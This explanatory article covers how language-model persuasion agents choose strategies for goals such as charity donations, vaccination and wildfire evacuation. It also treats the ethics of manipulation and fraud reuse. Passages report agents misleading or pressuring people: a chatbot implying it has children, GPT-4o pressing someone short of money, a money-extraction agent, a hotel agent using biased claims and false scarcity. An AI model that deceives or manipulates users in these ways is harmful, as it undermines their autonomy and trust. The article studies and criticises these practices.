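# How language-model dialogue agents choose persuasion strategies for prosocial goals

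## What a persuasive dialogue agent is and what it must decide

A persuasive dialogue agent is a computer program that converses with a person to change what that person believes or does. Current agents run on large language models, which are AI models that learn from large amounts of text to write, translate or summarise. Some agents have commercial aims, such as selling a product. Others have prosocial goals, which are outcomes their designers believe benefit other people or the person in the conversation, such as donating to charity, getting vaccinated or leaving the path of a wildfire early.

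Researchers call the party who tries to bring about the change the persuader and the other party the persuadee. Here the persuader is the agent, except in studies where a person played that role. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as influence through communication, whether by argument, emotion or appeal to authority, without force or coercion. This definition covers both a fair summary of the evidence and a blatant appeal to emotion. Where persuasion becomes manipulation is a separate question.

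Suppose a persuadee asks why anyone should give to Save the Children, an international children's charity. The agent could cite the charity's record, describe children in a war zone, ask whether the persuadee has children, or remark that even a few cents would help. Each of these is a persuasion strategy, a type of move meant to change a belief or an action. Much of what a persuader says is not strategic, such as greetings, answers to questions and thanks. A dialogue act is a label for what an utterance does, and it covers both strategies and neutral moves. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook chapter *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, trace the idea to the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein, J. L. Austin and John Searle, who treated utterances as a kind of action. The dialogue policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next dialogue act based on the conversation so far. A designer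 can write that rule by hand, or a program can learn it from data.

### One turn of the loop

After each reply from the persuadee, the agent judges where the persuadee now stands, chooses a strategy and writes the next utterance. In *DiPS*, for example, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026) built a program that plays an emergency operator and tries to persuade a reluctant resident to evacuate from a wildfire.

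To read the reply, the program converts the resident's recent utterances into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Judging the resident's state is harder, because the resident's beliefs, emotions and sense of how dangerous the fire is matter most, and the operator can only infer them from the words. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the conversation as a partially observable decision process, in which a hidden state changes after every operator utterance and the operator must act on the visible history alone. In practice, the program uses the embedding in place of the hidden state. It does not explicitly label the resident as frightened or sceptical, so any hints of this in the resident's words are represented only in the embedding.

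The program then chooses an operator style, such as empathetic, directive or informational. It has learned a function *Q*(*h*, *z*) that estimates how well the conversation will eventually turn out if the operator uses style *z* now, given the conversation so far, *h*. It computes *Q* for every available style and picks the one with the highest value. Because *Q* estimates the final outcome rather than the next reply, a question that gains nothing immediately can still score highest if it tends to lead to agreement later.

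In the last step, the program puts a description of the chosen style and examples from earlier dialogues into a prompt, the input text for a language model. The model then generates the operator's next words. The resident answers, and the loop repeats until a human resident ends the conversation or another language model, used as a judge, classifies it as finished.

After choosing a strategy, the agent must still choose the wording. Jurafsky and Martin call this last step sentence realisation, and one act can be expressed in many different sentences. This matters when comparing strategies, because an emotional appeal may fail due to the appeal itself or a clumsy sentence.

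### PersuasionForGood

Researchers need records of persuasion to learn a dialogue policy, or even to describe one. An early and widely used collection is PersuasionForGood, which contains 1,017 typed conversations between people. For *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,285 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paired them up.

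Before talking, the participants filled in a survey of 62 questions on personality, moral concerns, values and decision-making style. The researchers reduced each person's answers to 23 scores. They then assigned the roles of persuader and persuadee at random, to avoid systematically pairing persuaders who had a particular manner with persuadees of a particular type. Persuaders received tips on different strategies, with example sentences. Persuadees knew only that the conversation would be about a charity.

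Each participant had to complete at least ten turns, and a turn could contain several sentences. Afterwards, both parties privately entered how much of their task payment, if any, to give to Save the Children. Of the 1,017 persuadees, 545 (54%) donated, as did 424 of the persuaders (42%). The average donation was $0.35.

Wang and colleagues labelled 300 of the conversations sentence by sentence. Among the persuadees who agreed to donate in those conversations, 43% (88 people) then gave nothing. A measure based on what people said in the chat, rather than on the private box, would have counted all 88 as successes.

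In one conversation that the paper prints in full, the persuader opens by asking whether the persuadee is interested in protecting children's rights. The annotators label this a source-related inquiry, a question about the persuadee's awareness of the organisation. The persuadee says yes, and the persuader makes a credibility appeal by introducing Save the Children and explaining what donations pay for. When the persuadee asks whether this is the group that used to arrange child sponsorship, the persuader gives the charity's web address and adds that it helps children all over the world, which is also a credibility appeal. In the same turn, the persuader switches to an emotion appeal, describing Syrian children who have grown up under daily threat and citing a report that violence killed or injured 1,000 children in two months.

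A little later, the persuadee asks whether the persuader works for the charity. The persuader says no, but mentions planning to donate some of the survey payment. This is self-modelling, in which the persuader sets an example. The persuader then explains how the money reaches the charity, which the annotators label donation information, and only afterwards asks for a donation. The annotators mark the request as a dialogue act but not as a strategy, because every conversation in the collection has to contain a request. The persuadee offers to match whatever the persuader gives, and they settle on $0.30 each.

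A single turn in this exchange can hold several strategies, so an agent that picks one per turn behaves more simply than the people it learns from. Some labels also fit only loosely, which matters for building an agent. Near the end, the persuader remarks that a small amount of money can mean a lot to people in poor countries. The annotators label this foot-in-the-door, the strategy of starting with a small request and following it with a larger one. The remark does encourage small gifts, but it comes after the persuader has raised the idea of giving the full payment.

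### From classifiers and templates to language models

Dialogue systems are much older than language models. ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, matched patterns in the user's text and responded by rule. In 1977, a travel-planning system called GUS introduced the frame, essentially a form with slots for items such as the destination and date. According to Jurafsky and Martin, frames dominated industrial systems for over 30 years. The early commercial versions had a very simple dialogue policy of asking questions until every slot was full, then looking up the answer and reporting it. This policy doesn't suit persuasion, because no set of answers completes the task and the persuadee may not want it completed.

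The first chatbot built on PersuasionForGood kept the modular design of those systems but replaced the form with an agenda. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, gave it three modules, which closely match the loop above. The first was a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. It assigned each of the persuadee's replies to one of 14 dialogue acts, such as agreeing to donate or asking about the organisation. The second module chose the chatbot's next act by following a hand-written agenda, which began with questions (in most versions of the experiment) and then went through the appeals in a fixed order: credibility, emotion, logic, self-modelling, foot-in-the-door, personal story. If the persuadee asked a factual question, the chatbot answered it and resumed the agenda where it had left off. The third module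 produced the text. It used fixed templates for the questions, and for the appeals it used lines written by human persuaders in PersuasionForGood.

In one published conversation, the persuadee offers $1. The classifier labels such a reply as agreement to donate, and the agenda follows agreement with a request for more, so the chatbot asks whether the persuadee would consider donating more. The persuadee raises the donation to $2, their entire payment for the task.

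The weak point was the first step, classifying the user's reply. On test conversations the classifier was right 62% of the time, and hand-written rules raised this to 84.1%, which still left about one reply in six mislabeled. When the label is wrong, the policy makes the wrong move even if its rules are sensible. Some participants complained that their partner kept asking after they had answered, and Shi and colleagues suspect classification errors. Even so, 45% of the 790 participants donated. In an earlier study with human persuaders, 54% donated, but that study recruited different participants, so the gap is only a rough guide to how far the chatbot fell short.

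Language models made most of this machinery optional. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) used a chatbot to encourage parents to vaccinate their children against human papillomavirus, a cause of several cancers. Their prompt for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, included each parent's main reason for not having vaccinated. They used no script, classifier of replies or extra training, so the model handled the whole loop.

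Designers who want more influence over the model's behaviour commonly use two kinds of training. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on additional data, such as good persuasive conversations, to suit it to a particular task. Reinforcement learning rewards a program for desirable results and penalises undesirable ones, so it learns to favour choices that led to reward. The selector in DiPS was trained by reinforcement learning on past dialogues. Each dialogue received a reward of 1 at its final turn if the resident agreed to evacuate, and 0 otherwise.

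The prompt can also fix the strategy or leave the choice to the model. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) wrote seven prompts that each assigned the model one strategy, so the researchers had made the choice before the conversation began. An eighth prompt described all seven strategies and let the model pick among them as the conversation went on, which put the dialogue policy inside the language model.

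That is convenient, but it makes the choice harder to inspect, so some designers have kept a separate selector. The survey *The Future of Cognitive Strategy-enhanced Persuasive Dialogue Agents* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) still presents the general design as predicting a strategy and then producing a response that depends on it. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) describes a donation agent that classifies each reply, selects a strategy and retrieves a suitable response, with a language model as an optional fallback. The stated reasons for this design are control over the data and a policy that people can interpret. However, a separate selector can misread replies, and Zhang and colleagues warn that an agent that changes style in mid-conversation may sound incoherent.

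### The goals that researchers have tried

Researchers studied charitable giving first, partly because the task is simple and the result is easy to count, and it remains a standard test. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The AI was more than three times as effective at raising real money for Save the Children.

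A second goal is to talk people out of false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that dialogues with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Other studies have found that chatbots can also talk people into such beliefs, so whether the persuasion is prosocial depends on the designer's goal rather than the technique. Persuading people to evacuate is a newer goal, so far studied only in simulation. The residents in the DiPS experiments were language models or people playing a part.

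Research on persuasion for health goals has adopted methods from medicine, especially the randomised trial. Researchers assign people to groups by chance, so that the groups differ on average only in what they are then given. A control group gets nothing, or something neutral, to show what would have happened anyway. Sehgal and colleagues randomised 1,297 parents to receive no message, government health leaflets, or a conversation of at least three minutes with one of two versions of their chatbot. Both versions raised parents' stated intention to vaccinate straight after the conversation compared with no message, but neither did better than the leaflets. None of the interventions increased the number of parents who later reported a vaccination. Whether the chatbot "worked" therefore depends on both the comparison and the outcome measured. Researchers distinguish attitude outcomes, which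 are what people say they think or intend, from behavioural outcomes, which are what people go on to do.

Trials often report results in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. In the second of the political-action experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, people who had talked with a persuasive AI were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition than a control group who had chatted with an AI about something neutral. If, hypothetically, 30% of the control group had signed, about 50% of the other group would have. The 54% in PersuasionForGood does not measure this kind of effect, because every persuadee in that collection faced a persuader and the data cannot show how many would have given without one.

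## Listing and labelling persuasion strategies

An agent can choose only among the strategies it has been given, so its designer must first decide which strategies to list and how finely to divide them. Researchers have no standard list. According to the website Changing Minds, Kathy Kellermann and Tim Cole found over 820 persuasive strategies in the academic literature and in 1994 reduced them to 64. Lists for dialogue agents are usually shorter. A short list leaves more past examples of each strategy to learn from, and people can apply it more consistently, but it combines moves that a longer list would separate, such as evoking sympathy and making someone feel guilty.

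### The ten PersuasionForGood labels

Many later systems use the list that Wang and colleagues drew up for PersuasionForGood. The list has seven appeals, which try to change the persuadee's attitude or decision, and three kinds of inquiry, questions that build rapport and help the persuader tailor later appeals. The last column of the table below shows how many sentences received each label in the 300 annotated conversations.

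| Label | What the persuader does | Example | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | Gives reasons and evidence | A donation could help many young children | 325 |
| Emotion appeal | Tries to evoke a particular feeling | "This should make you mad and want to help." | 237 |
| Credibility appeal | Cites the charity's credentials or results | The charity has high ratings | 779 |
| Foot-in-the-door | Starts with a small request | Just $1 a day can feed a child for a month | 134 |
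| Self-modelling | Sets an example | "I will match your donation." | 150 |
| Personal story | Tells of someone's experience of giving or receiving | My brother and I gave to charity instead of exchanging birthday gifts | 91 |
| Donation information | Explains how to donate | The donation comes out of your task payment | 362 |
| Source-related inquiry | Asks whether the persuadee knows the charity | "Have you heard of Save the Children?" | 167 |
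| Task-related inquiry | Asks for opinions or expectations | "What do you think of the charity?" | 180 |
| Personal-related inquiry | Asks about relevant experience | "Do you have kids?" | 151 |

The other 1,737 sentences, 40% of the total, contained no strategy. Some of the examples, such as the promise to match a donation, are untrue when a machine says them.

The ten labels overlap. Wang and colleagues define emotion appeal to include telling stories and evoking empathy, anger or guilt, so stories fit two labels. Guilt has no label of its own, so a designer cannot use these labels to specify that an agent should use empathy but avoid guilt. Foot-in-the-door also overlaps with other strategies, since a persuader who says that even five cents can help save a child's life is making a small request and giving a reason to grant it.

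### The psychology behind the lists

Three of the ten labels go back to Aristotle, who, as Chen and colleagues note, named credibility, emotion and logic as the basic elements of persuasion.

Longer lists came from research on compliance gaining, the study of how people get others to do things. In 1967 Gerald Marwell and David Schmitt published 16 tactics, including promises, threats, favours done in advance, reminders of a debt and appeals to morality. Boster (1977), in *An Empathy Model of Compliance-Gaining Message Selection*, reports that they wrote one message per tactic for each of four imagined situations and asked 608 undergraduates which of the 64 messages they would use. In one message, a father urges his son to study by saying that it will lead to a good college record and an exciting job. The study measured what people were willing to say and did not test whether the messages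 worked.

Boster found that these categories overlap too. If the father says that the boy's friends would be proud of him for doing well in maths, the message fits both "positive esteem" and "positive expertise", which covers any good consequence of complying. When Boster reanalysed the data, a single dimension accounted for whether the students accepted or rejected a message, namely how pleasant or hurtful they expected the listener to find it. People were also willing to use more hurtful messages when persuading someone "for his own good". Designers of prosocial agents may be tempted to do the same.

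*The Science of Persuasion* (Cialdini, 2001) describes six tendencies that lead people to comply with requests: returning favours, staying consistent with past commitments, following what others do, agreeing with people they like, deferring to authority and valuing what is scarce. When an American veterans' charity added free address labels to its letters, the share of successful appeals rose from about 18% to 35%. A concession can also prompt people to return the favour. Cialdini's team asked passers-by to accompany young detainees on a trip to the zoo, and 17% agreed. The researchers first asked another group for two years of weekly volunteering, which everyone refused, and then made the zoo request, to which 50% agreed. Psychologists call this technique door-in-the-face.

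Foot-in-the-door relies on consistency. In an Israeli study that Cialdini cites, researchers asked residents to sign a petition supporting people with disabilities and returned two weeks later to ask for money. Signing the petition nearly doubled contributions. Cialdini has since added a seventh principle, unity, according to Influence at Work's *The Science of Persuasion*.

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model describes two ways people process a message. On the central route, they think hard about it, so its effect depends on the strength of the argument. On the peripheral route, they rely on simple cues, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert. Macmillan's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, a textbook section, explains that the route depends on the person's motivation and ability to think about the message. Knowing the strategy label is therefore not enough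 to predict which route a persuadee will take. One person may examine a statistic about child hunger as evidence, while another takes it as a sign that the speaker is well informed.

### Forty-one strategies in eleven categories

In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter*, Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) wanted to know which strategies are associated with donations across all of PersuasionForGood, and they judged ten labels too coarse. They took 45 candidate strategies from Cialdini, from Marwell and Schmitt, and from work on fear, framing and emotional manipulation. After merging those that were hard to tell apart in a pilot, they had 41 strategies in 11 categories, plus nine labels for managing the conversation. Empathy, sympathy and fear each have a label under emotional influence, while guilt induction has one under norms, morality and values because it works through a sense of obligation.

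Qwen3:30b, Mistral-Small-3.2 and Phi-4, three language models with downloadable weights, labelled the strategies. For each of the 10,600 persuader turns, the model received the turn, up to five earlier turns and the full set of definitions. It chose a category and then one strategy within it, even if the turn contained several.

Much of the extra detail in the 41-strategy list went unused. Qwen, the main labeller, never assigned five of the strategies, and only 22 appeared in at least 20 conversations. Qwen labelled 928 turns as rational appeal and only 45 as logical appeal, so separating the two probably adds little. Threats were rare, as expected in polite conversations between strangers about a charity.

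Researchers also disagree about what counts as a strategy. Wang and colleagues count asking whether the persuadee has heard of the charity as a strategy, but Petrova and colleagues class it as conversation management. Chen and colleagues even include greetings among their strategies. Researchers sometimes classify the same technique differently, too. Cialdini explains door-in-the-face by reciprocity, whereas Petrova and colleagues place it under commitment and consistency. Results for "inquiries" or "reciprocity" may therefore concern different sentences in different studies.

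### How well labellers agree

Two labellers can agree often by luck, especially when one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two labellers agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each uses each label, then

kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Suppose two models each label 44% of turns as conversation management and 56% as persuasion. By chance, they would agree on 0.44² + 0.56², or about 50.7%, of turns. If they agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.507) / (1 − 0.507), or about 0.68. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

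Krippendorff's alpha is similar but is calculated from disagreement. It is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle more than two labellers, which suited Wang and colleagues, who had four research assistants. The assistants labelled ten conversations, discussed their differences and revised the scheme. After two rounds of practice on five more conversations, alpha was above 0.70 for every category. Each assistant then labelled a share of the remaining conversations alone, so alpha measures their agreement just after training and does not directly measure the quality of the other labels.

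On the long list, kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.38 to 0.54, conventionally considered fair to moderate agreement. All three models chose the same label on only 34.1% of turns. Merging the strategies into their categories raised kappa only to between 0.44 and 0.62, partly because the models often confused rational appeals with credibility appeals, which belong to different categories. The models agreed much more on whether a turn was persuasive at all, with kappa between 0.66 and 0.75.

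The models also differed in how often they used a given label. Qwen applied the guilt induction label to 104 conversations, Mistral to 35 and Phi-4 to 36, and all three applied it to only 16 of the same conversations.

These figures suggest that long lists are harder to apply, but length was not the only difference. Trained human labellers applied the short list to single sentences, while models without task-specific training applied the long one to whole turns. Nobody has measured how well people agree on the 41 labels, but Petrova and colleagues asked one expert to review 100 of Qwen's labels, and the expert accepted 84. Most of the 16 rejected labels involved similar strategies, such as emotional appeal and empathy appeal. Agreement would probably have been lower than 84% if the expert had labelled the turns without seeing Qwen's answers.

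### What wrong labels do to a planner

A planner is a program that learns a dialogue policy, often from conversations with labelled strategies and known outcomes. Wrong labels mix the results of different strategies. Suppose that 60% of people donate after strategy A and 40% after strategy B, but a fifth of the turns under each label actually use the other strategy. The measured donation rates will be 56% for A (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40) and 44% for B. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12, and with few conversations the planner may not detect it. Petrova and colleagues warn that noise may have weakened their estimates in this way.

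Labelling errors that depend on the conversation can be more misleading than errors that don't. For example, a model given the preceding turns might be more likely to label a remark as guilt induction if the persuadee has just refused. Guilt induction would then look less effective than it is, because the label would partly reflect the earlier refusal.

Rare strategies are especially prone to mislabelling. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on their ten labels plus a "no strategy" label, and it was right on 74.8% of sentences. Its macro F1, a score that gives rare and common labels equal weight, was only 59.6%. The main source of error was personal story, the rarest label, which the classifier sometimes mislabelled as emotion appeal. An agent that uses such labels to retrieve example sentences could choose a personal story but produce an emotion appeal.

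Agents that choose a persuasion strategy before writing each sentence have an exact record of their choice, but someone still has to check that the sentence uses that strategy.

### A list drawn from several disciplines

In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026), Nozue, Nakano and colleagues tested whether a longer list of strategies makes an agent more persuasive. With help from language models, they expanded the ten labels to 31 strategies in seven categories, drawing on social psychology, behavioural economics and communication theory. The additions include door-in-the-face, reciprocity, scarcity, time pressure and framing (presenting the same outcome as a benefit gained or a loss avoided).

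The persuader was GPT-4o, which read the list in its prompt, reasoned about the conversation, named a strategy and wrote one sentence in Japanese. Another copy of GPT-4o, the user simulator, played the persuadee. It played 300 characters based on the profiles of real PersuasionForGood persuadees, and each began with one of five attitudes, from very keen to donate to explicitly unwilling. After every turn, a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the persuadee's intention ten times. A conversation succeeded if, within ten turns, most of the judgements after a turn were "donate".

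| What the agent received | Success with all 300 | Success with the 62 least willing |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 55.3% | 8.1% |
| Ten labels | 76.0% | 33.9% |
| Ten labels with definitions | 70.7% | 24.2% |
| 31 labels | 83.0% | 46.8% |
| 31 labels with descriptions | 83.3% | 50.0% |

With the full 31-strategy prompt, the agent persuaded 31 of the 62 least willing characters, compared with 21 for the agent that had only the ten labels. When Nozue and colleagues repeated the test in English, the counts fell to 14 with the full prompt and 6 with only the labels.

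The new strategies may not have produced the gain. In the Japanese test, five of the original labels (emotion appeal, foot-in-the-door, source-related inquiry, logical appeal and credibility appeal) accounted for 84% of the agent's utterances under the full prompt. Time pressure and scarcity each accounted for less than 2%, and the agent almost never used reciprocity. In a second test, another model compared single replies in 1,000 scenarios from 35 fields. It judged the agent with the longer list better in 35.1% of cases and the ten-label agent better in 25.7%. In the 327 cases where the agent with the longer list used an added strategy, its lead was smaller, at 35.2% to 29.4%. The longer prompt may have helped mainly by changing how the agent used the original strategies.

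Two human raters also compared 300 pairs of the simulated donation conversations. They preferred the agent with the longer list 72.5% of the time and the ten-label agent 18.7%, although their agreement was only 0.375 (kappa). They complained that the agent sometimes pressed its suggestions without enough empathy and repeated itself. In one failed conversation, an agent asks for $1 and the persuadee replies that money is tight. The agent later asks the persuadee to imagine what that dollar could mean to a child affected by war, and the persuadee again says they can't afford to donate. Nozue and colleagues conclude that asking GPT-4o to choose a strategy by reasoning does not reliably produce one that suits the situation.

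## Deciding which goals and tactics are acceptable

If a planner earns reward only when people donate, it will learn to use guilt and lies wherever they raise donations. The designer therefore has to decide before training which goals and strategies to allow. A list of strategies is not enough, because an agent can misuse a strategy on the list. GPT-4o did this when it pressed a persuadee who had said that money was tight.

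### Rational persuasion, manipulation and deception

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by how each works. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation misrepresents information or exploits cognitive biases (predictable errors of judgement) and heuristics (mental shortcuts), in ways likely to undermine people's ability to decide for themselves. Deception, which creates false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation.

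A manipulator can bypass a person's reasoning, so that the person never notices or assesses the influence. A manipulator can also counter that reasoning by stirring up a feeling that the person notices but that overrides their judgement. Countering someone's reasoning doesn't require a false belief, so a designer who checks only whether each of the agent's sentences is true will miss some manipulation.

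An appeal can use a heuristic without being manipulative. A persuadee who trusts a charity because of its high rating is taking a shortcut that is usually sensible. An agent that cites a genuine rating helps that person decide, but if it invents the rating, it uses the shortcut to mislead them.

El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. Manipulation harms people's autonomy whatever the outcome. Rational persuasion does not, but it can still lead to harm, for example if someone follows good advice to give a child a nutritious meal and the child turns out to be allergic to an ingredient. The paper focuses on process, partly because people agree more about the wrongness of manipulation than about which outcomes are harmful.

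El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is hard to maintain in practice. A fitness coach may cite proven health benefits and shame a client's body in the same session.

### Guilt, urgency and one-sided stories

Guilt is a hard case because emotions can properly inform a decision. El-Sayed and colleagues accept this, but they classify stirring up negative emotions as a manipulative strategy and cite evidence that guilt makes people more likely to comply. Suppose someone promised last week to donate and forgot. A reminder may make them feel guilty, but the promise is a real reason to give. Telling a stranger that only a heartless person would refuse gives them no such reason and just makes refusing unpleasant. A useful test is whether the person would still feel guilty after hearing a full and accurate account of the situation. Guilt may not even help the charity, since it is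 associated with fewer donations in PersuasionForGood.

Whether an appeal to urgency is acceptable depends more directly on the facts. In a wildfire, the time left to escape may be the most important thing a resident can learn, and an operator who plays down the urgency misleads them. A charity that will accept the same gift tomorrow has no such deadline, so an agent that invents one is lying to limit the persuadee's time to think. The decision is harder when the danger is real but its timing is uncertain. If the forecast is that a fire will arrive in anywhere from 20 minutes to three hours, an operator can convey the urgency honestly by giving that range and recommending that the resident leave now. Saying that the fire will arrive in 20 minutes, as an operator might be tempted to do, would claim more certainty than the forecast supports.

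A true but one-sided story is harder to judge, because every persuader has to choose what to include. El-Sayed and colleagues call omitting relevant information cherry-picking, and place it in a group of techniques they rate as less risky than outright deception. An omission matters most when the missing fact would probably change the persuadee's decision, or when the persuadee has asked about it. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), an agent asked for donations, and one participant declined to give more because they thought the charity's chief executive and staff earned too much. If an agent answered that objection with a true story about a hungry child, it would be avoiding the participant's reason for refusing.

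### Sorting the ten PersuasionForGood strategies

People wrote the sentences in PersuasionForGood, and some are honest only when a person says them. A paid participant can keep the promise "I will match your donation," but a chatbot has no money of its own. One persuader wrote about giving to charity with their brother instead of exchanging birthday gifts, which may well be true of that person but would be false if a chatbot said it.

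The table below shows one way to apply the distinctions above to the ten strategies. It assumes that the agent has said it is an AI and that its factual claims are true, which someone has to check separately.

| Strategy | Status for an agent | Condition or honest replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | Acceptable | |
| Donation information | Acceptable | |
| Source-related inquiry | Acceptable | |
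| Task-related inquiry | Acceptable | |
| Credibility appeal | Acceptable on conditions | Use current ratings and answer questions about criticism |
| Emotion appeal | Acceptable on conditions | Describe real events without blaming the persuadee |
| Foot-in-the-door | Acceptable on conditions | Accept the small gift if the persuadee wants to stop there |
| Personal-related inquiry | Acceptable on conditions | Explain why the agent is asking and let the persuadee decline |
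| Self-modelling | Untrue from a machine | Report what real donors have done |
| Personal story | Untrue in the first person | Retell a real person's story, with permission, as theirs |

Foot-in-the-door needs a condition because the persuadee may not know that a larger request will follow the first. The chatbot that Shi and colleagues built always made a larger request. A persuadee can refuse it, but having just agreed to the smaller one makes refusing harder.

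A designer can often keep the useful part of an untrue sentence. For example, if a sponsor has agreed to match donations, the agent can say so. El-Sayed and colleagues treat a promised reward as deceptive only if nobody delivers it. Dropping the self-modelling and personal-story strategies altogether would remove little training data, only 241 of the 2,576 sentences (about 9%) that Wang and colleagues labelled with a strategy.

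Removing two labels would not remove every false claim, though. In one conversation published by Shi and colleagues, the persuadee mentions having two children. The chatbot calls the refugee crisis crazy and says it isn't sure what it would do "if I was raising my kids in Syria", implying that it has children. A human persuader wrote that line, and the program retrieved it by searching for earlier conversations in which the persuadee had said something similar. The line reads like an emotion appeal, so a filter for personal stories could easily miss it.

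The designer therefore has to check each sentence for implied claims about the agent, such as that it has children, money or memories. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that AI systems have no emotions and cannot form bonds, so a friendly agent that seems to care about the persuadee may create the false belief that it does. They suggest using prompts to forbid particular manipulative techniques and classifiers to detect them, but warn that prompts are fragile.

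### Who decides that a goal is prosocial

A persuasive agent's goal can be bad even if its tactics are honest. Wang and colleagues write that designers must begin with an intention to benefit the people being persuaded, yet they justify their own task, which asks people to donate money, by its benefit to children. Many people value giving and are glad to be asked, so donating may benefit them too. But whether it does depends on what each person cares about and can afford, which the designer usually doesn't know.

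Goals that concern the persuadee's welfare raise the problem of paternalism, or interfering with people's choices for their own good. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of an AI that persuades users to count calories, which may help one person reach a healthy weight but harm another who is already underweight.

One reply is that persuasion is acceptable when people consent to it. People seek out persuasion when they sign up for coaching or a weight-management programme, and Wang and colleagues suggest building agents that help people exercise more or meet other goals of their own. Consent is harder to obtain when the persuadee does not share the goal, as with someone who believes a conspiracy theory or does not want a vaccine, though such a person can still agree to hear the other side. The persuadees in PersuasionForGood did not clearly agree even to that, because they knew only that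 they would discuss a charity. Researchers have a reason to be vague, since announcing the purpose might change the result.

Another reply is to restrict the agent to offering reasons and evidence, so that the persuadee can reject the designer's idea of what is good for them. El-Sayed and colleagues note that medical ethicists have generally held that rational persuasion is always permissible because it respects people's capacity to reason. The restriction answers much of the worry about paternalism, provided that the persuadee can follow the argument. El-Sayed and colleagues do not count technical language that the persuadee cannot understand as rational persuasion, even if the reasoning is sound.

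This restriction is harder to defend in emergencies. Many philosophers consider manipulation wrong in itself but accept that other considerations can outweigh the wrong, as saving a resident from a fire plausibly does. But an agent with that exception built in may be mistaken about the danger, and residents who catch it in a lie may ignore the next warning. If a named official authorises an exception, someone can at least answer for it afterwards, which is not the case when a planner may lie whenever lying scores highest.

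Someone has to approve the goal, and the organisation that benefits is poorly placed to do so alone. El-Sayed and colleagues recommend extensive discussion with the people affected and want users to be able to say how much influence they will accept. Shi and colleagues treat donation as a relatively safe goal and call for more caution with contentious ones such as vaccination and voting. By that standard, a children's charity could reasonably start with a modest request to adults who know its purpose, while a health agency would need wider agreement before trying to change parents' minds about vaccination.

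### Using the same methods for sales or fraud

Developers can easily repurpose a prosocial agent. For example, the planner in DiPS receives a reward when a resident agrees to evacuate, but a developer could reward a purchase or a bank transfer instead without changing the learning method.

Fan and colleagues built three agents on GPT-4o with different instructions. One asked for donations to Save the Children. Another, based on an OpenAI test called MakeMePay, tried to get money by any means, for no specific cause. The third helped people book a hotel and promoted certain options as "featured".

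The researchers classed the donation and hotel agents as ethical and the MakeMePay agent as malicious, but the hotel agent's ordinary commercial purpose did not ensure more honest tactics. GPT-4o labeled 23.2% of the hotel agent's sentences as biased information and 15% as scarcity, compared with 9.4% and 6.4% of the MakeMePay agent's sentences.

Research intended to protect people from unethical persuasion could also help fraudsters choose targets. Shi and colleagues looked for traits that predicted donating, partly to prepare defences against such persuasion. They found that men, people with medium incomes and people who scored highly on caring were more likely to give.

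Defenders of the research can reply that fraudsters already have access to persuasive general-purpose models, so withholding work on charitable agents would protect few people. This argument is convincing for an agent that is little more than a prompt, but developers have more reason to restrict access to a trained planner or a dataset that links personal traits to successful appeals, because either would save a fraudster real work.

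### What happens when people know they are talking to an AI

Wang and colleagues argue that persuadees should know they are talking to a machine and be able to contact the people behind it. Disclosure prevents one kind of deception, but its effect on persuasion is less clear.

In a 2020 experiment, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a chatbot named either "Jessie" or "Jessie (bot)", with the name shown beside every message. Even so, 36.1% of those who saw the bot label thought they were talking to a human, compared with 34.3% of those who saw only the name. Because the label barely changed what people believed, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of knowing that one is talking to a bot.

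People who believed their partner was human were more likely to donate, but the researchers could not assign that belief at random. A smoother conversation might have made people both more generous and more likely to think they were talking to a person. Among participants who believed the label they saw, those with the bot label donated less often, but this comparison has a similar weakness because it leaves out everyone who doubted the label. The participants least likely to donate saw the label "Jessie" and suspected a bot, which suggests that an agent caught posing as human may do worse than one that discloses it is a bot.

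More recent experiments that used a language model instead of templates suggest the opposite. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies by Tomaino and S. Jung in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. In fact, a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were more persuaded.

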